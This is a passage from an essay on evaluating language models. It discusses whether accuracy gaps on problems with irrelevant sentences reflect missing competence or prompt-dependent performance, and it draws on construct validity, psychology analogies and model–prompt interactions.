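If the prompts may share an obstacle, the probability of absence can never pass 71%, however many prompts the team tries. Removing the obstacle would help more than adding prompts. If the team were sure the obstacle was gone, five failures would raise the probability from 50% to 97%.

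The 0.3 is also a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the prompts are poor and each has only a 0.1 chance of bringing out an ability the model has, the probability that the ability is absent rises to 63% after five independent failures. If the prompts are good and the chance is 0.6, it rises to 99%. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompts that don't mention distractors may be closer to the poor case for problems with irrelevant sentences.

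In this example, one success would prove that the ability is present, because the example assumes that a model without the ability never appears to have it. In a real test, luck or a giveaway could produce a false success. If that would happen 5% of the time when the ability is absent, then starting again from even odds, one success makes it 86% likely that the ability is present. That is about as much evidence for the ability as five independent failures are against it. The team can strengthen the evidence by repeating the successful prompt on new questions.

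### What different prompts have in common

Prompting methods differ less than their names suggest, because an experiment usually holds all of these fixed:

- The question text, with any fault or ambiguity in the alteration.
- The tokeniser, the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper, uses it to explain why models have struggled to count the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. A typo such as "shevles" also reaches the model as the same odd pieces whether the prompt is zero-shot or chain-of-thought.
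- The scorer, with any tendency to reject correct answers.
- The training data. If nearly every number in a model's training problems was needed for the answer, the model may have learned to use every number it sees. Few ordinary prompts would undo that habit, but the model might still be able to tell which facts matter.
- The experimenter. The same person often writes all the prompts, with one idea of what a helpful prompt looks like, and may put the same unhelpful instruction in each.

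A test that changes one of these is usually more informative than another template. For example, the team could have people regrade the replies, or ask researchers elsewhere to write new prompts without seeing the old ones. To work around the tokeniser, they could have the model rewrite the question with correct spelling and then answer the corrected version. Harding and Sharadin cite work in which splitting the text differently significantly improved models' results on a set of abstract puzzles, with no change to the models.

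The training data are harder to change, but researchers can test a second model with different training. If it has the same gap under the same prompts, the questions or the scoring become more likely causes. If it has no gap, the cause is probably something about the original model, though that could be a tendency in how it answers rather than a missing ability.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because infants and animals often fail tests for reasons unrelated to what the tests are meant to measure. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is how it behaves on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines too, and gives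 an example of each way an investigation can turn out.

Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that objects fall. To test this, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, apparently because they had expected them to fall, so dropping the toys was a failure of performance rather than knowledge.

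Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never learn to speak. This could be because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since Nim still failed after the researchers removed the most obvious obstacle, Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

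The researchers identified a possible obstacle and chose a test that avoided it, rather than just asking Nim to speak in several different ways. Five standard prompting methods are a weaker test if none of them addresses a particular reason for the failure.

A few demonstrations did remove an apparent failure in a case that Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Lakretz and colleagues had tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The dogs that the cat that the boys feed chases run away." The task was to match each verb to its subject, and people did better. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting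 than the people had seen. The models could therefore handle such sentences, despite their poor zero-shot results.

Small models may be especially likely to fail for such reasons. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared pairs of tests that target the same ability but make different extra demands. For instance, one test might check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, while the other has the model answer a written question about which is more correct. Models generally scored lower on the more demanding test, and the difference was greatest for those with fewer parameters or less training. In terms of the worked example, a given prompt may be less likely to bring out a small model's ability, so a small model's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

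Hu and Frank also separate a test's demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the sums into word problems adds a demand that isn't arithmetic. An irrelevant sentence is harder to classify because its role depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can do two-step arithmetic, the sentence about the librarian's daughter is an extra demand, and failing because of it doesn't show that the model can't do the arithmetic. But the same sentence is a necessary part of the test if the claim is that a model can tell which facts matter.

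A similar dispute concerns analogies. A typical problem asks what change to "pqrs" would match the change from "abc" to "abd". Lewis and Mitchell found that models did much worse when the problem used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that this extra demand could explain the gap. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference talk, defends the original conclusion by pointing out that people solved the shuffled problems about as well as the ordinary ones. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about whether tracking positions in an unfamiliar alphabet is part of reasoning by analogy,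 and testing another prompt wouldn't settle that.

Behavioural tests may miss some abilities altogether. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that learned addition in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. At one stage of training, a network had already formed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results on new problems. A tester who saw only the answers would have underestimated what the network had learned.

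### What the user meets

All this may not matter to someone who runs a homework service, because users are affected by how the model actually performs. Pupils send questions with their own typos and stray details. If the service tells a pupil that 62 books remain on the shelves, it doesn't help the pupil that the model would have said 50 under a prompt nobody sent.

Harding and Sharadin allow for this view with what they call deployment-specific abilities. To test for one, a team varies only what users can change, holds everything else fixed, and uses the kinds of questions and alterations that will occur in practice. A model might then have an ability in general but not in a particular service, or the reverse. For example, a model that has memorised every question it will receive in a service can answer them all there, though it couldn't solve a new one.

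The service's owner needs both views. The owner uses the performance figure to decide whether to offer the service. If the figure is poor, the owner has to choose between a new prompt and a new model, and that choice depends on the model's competence.

### A stable score for the wrong thing

Even if the gap is the same under every prompt and the team has ruled out scoring errors, the test may not measure what its name suggests. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their test was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

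Bean and colleagues note that GSM8K, which its creators present as a test of reasoning, also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic. They propose measuring those skills separately and letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program calculates. Without such checks, a robustness gap on GSM8K could come from any of the three skills. A gap that came from arithmetic, as phi-2's apparently did on GSM-Symbolic, could appear under every prompt that leaves the arithmetic to the model, but it would be misleading to call it a weakness in reasoning.

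Agreement across prompts is evidence of reliability, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results. A test can be reliable without being valid. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a paper on using models to simulate survey respondents, warns that unusually high reliability can just reflect excessive similarity between answers. Four prompts that are nearly copies of one another could likewise produce agreement just because they are so similar.

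*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists use. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give related results. Discriminant validity means that these results are less closely related to results from tests of other abilities. If "ignoring irrelevant facts" is a single ability, models with small gaps on school problems should also have small gaps when someone adds irrelevant sentences to a reading test or a table of data. Gap sizes also shouldn't just reflect how good the models are at arithmetic.

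The results might not converge, since o1-preview coped well with irrelevant text in one experiment but not on GSM-NoOp. The two tests may measure different abilities, such as ignoring text that is plainly off the subject and judging whether a detail changes a quantity. Trying more prompts on GSM-NoOp alone would not reveal this difference, so a second kind of test is needed.

Checking how models reach their answers can also help. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles in which they had to work out a rule from example grids, then state both the rule and the answer. When the grids came as text, accuracy made the models look better than they were, because they often reached the right answer with a rule that the puzzle's designers hadn't intended. According to the conference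 essay, models stated the intended rule for about 70% of the puzzles they solved, compared with about 90% for people. When the grids came as images, accuracy made the models look worse than they were, because they sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. Text scores could therefore hide a weakness that an altered puzzle would expose, and image scores could make models seem to lack an ability when their difficulty was in seeing the puzzle.

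### When the gap changes with the prompt

If a gap shrinks under a new prompt, it is tempting to blame the old prompt and clear the model. These made-up drops in accuracy show why that is too quick:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 points | 5 points |
| Model Y | 5 points | 5 points |

The drop for model X with prompt A shrinks to 5 points after a switch to either prompt B or model Y, so it makes little sense to assign the gap to just the prompt or just the model. A team that tests only model X will find that prompt B removes most of the gap, and may conclude that prompt A caused it. But the need for prompt B is a weakness of model X that model Y doesn't have.

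Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether a model is really doing a task by changing its input in two ways. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". If the wording changes its answer, the model was probably doing something other than addition, even if its first answer was right.

The same test applies to the library problem. Under prompt A, a model answers 50 to the original question and 62 once the daughter's 12 books appear. Using every number in the text would explain both answers, while solving the problem would explain only the 50. The altered question therefore casts doubt on whether the model solved the original problem, even though its answer was correct. If the model answers 50 both times under prompt B, solving the problem is a good explanation of its answers under that prompt.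 In that case, the model has the ability but does something else under prompt A.

When Harding and Sharadin use this test, they discard any answer that the model doesn't seem to have reached by trying to do the task, and judge the ability on the rest. In a study of robustness, the discarded answers could include the failures the team wants to count. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when only a narrow range of questions remains, so a team that follows their procedure should report how many answers it discarded.

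Some sensitivity to wording is also reasonable, because rewording an ambiguous prompt may change its meaning. People's answers to survey questions vary too, sometimes even when researchers repeat exactly the same question, as Chidichimo and colleagues note. But the number of books on the shelves doesn't depend on anyone's mood or opinion, so there is little reason for answers to vary once the wording is clear.

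### Model and prompt as one system

Since both the model and the prompt affect the gap, a team could test the two together as a single system. One principled reason to do so is Harding and Sharadin's argument that the boundary between a model and its surroundings is largely a matter of convention, and that it makes sense to count whatever stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model. For example, if a homework service always places the same instructions before a pupil's question, those instructions are as much a part of the service as the model's weights.

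This suits commercial chatbots particularly well because their developers often add hidden instructions and filters, so outsiders can't test the weights alone. It also avoids arguing about which component deserves credit for model X's drop being 5 points with prompt B, since the answer doesn't matter to a pupil.

However, the result applies only to that combination of model and prompt. If the developer replaces the model, the team has to run the test again, even if the service keeps prompt B. Nor can the team tell from the combined figure which part to repair. Comparing models under a single shared prompt can also be unfair, since prompt A would make model X look much worse than model Y and prompt B would make them look equal. A team that wants to compare the models should test each under several prompts and publish all the results. To approve a service, a team can test just the prompt that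 the service uses.

### Matching the words to the evidence

Whichever unit a team chooses, it should name the ability narrowly, for instance as "ignoring irrelevant sentences" rather than "reasoning". The table gives wording that each kind of evidence could support, using irrelevant sentences as the example. It assumes that people have checked the questions and the scoring.

| What the team found | What it can write |
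|---|---|
| A clear drop under one prompt | "Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy by 20 points under this prompt." |
| A clear drop under each of four prompts | "The gap appeared under all four prompts we tried." |
| The same, and every pair of prompts passed an equivalence test | "The gap was the same under all four prompts, to within 5 points." |
| A clear drop under all 60 prompts drawn at random from a defined collection | "Probably fewer than 5% of the prompts in this collection would close the gap." |
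| Clear drops under prompts that differ in size | "The gap depends on the prompt, but none that we tried closed it." |
| An ordinary prompt that raises accuracy on altered questions to the level of the originals | "The model can ignore these sentences, but it does not do so reliably under other prompts." |
| Clear drops that remain after warnings, cleaning steps and more time to reason | "We found no way of asking that closes the gap, and the model may lack the ability to ignore these sentences." |
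| The same, with similar failures on other kinds of test and supporting evidence from inside the model | "The model probably lacks the ability to ignore irrelevant facts." |
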